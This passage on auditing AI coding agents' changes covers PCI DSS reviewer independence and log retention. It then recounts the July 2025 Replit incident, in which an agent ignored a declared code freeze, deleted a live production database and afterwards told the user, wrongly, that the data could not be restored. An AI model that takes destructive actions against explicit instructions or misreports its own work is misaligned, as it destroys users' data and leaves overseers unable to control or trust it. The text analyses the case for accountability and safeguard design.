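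An auditor typically picks a sample of changes and asks the company for the evidence behind each. The timeout change would pass easily because it has a ticket from the security team, a successful test run and an approval from a second person. An auditor who checks only that these documents exist has no reason to ask why the test succeeded.

When a company relies on manual code review under PCI DSS, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. This requirement is harder to apply when an agent writes the code. If Vogt asks an agent for a change, the safer reading is that she counts as the author and someone else must review it. She could argue that the agent is the author and she is the independent reviewer, but she chose the task, may have steered the agent and wants the change to go through.

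Retention periods vary too. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately. These logs record activity on the company's systems and don't necessarily include a coding agent's transcripts. A team that wants to use the transcripts to investigate a defect a year later has to include them in its own retention rules.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

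In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

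A reviewer could establish from the records what happened, in what order and against which instruction. The conversation showed that Lemkin had given the instruction before the deletion. The agent's displayed actions included the command, and a saved version of the database showed what had been lost.

The agent's own account was much less useful. It wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, but nothing in the public record can confirm that this is why it ran the command. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed.

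No approval record existed to examine, because the agent could change the live database without anyone's approval. Lemkin, the user, had plainly said no, but his instruction was only text in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Replit could have put a barrier between the agent and the live data. Masad announced afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

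The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's statements, so outsiders can't check whether the conversation left out any actions. They also can't tell from it who would have been liable if the data had been permanently lost. A complete log would have helped a court establish what happened, but liability would also have depended on Replit's terms of service and the applicable law.
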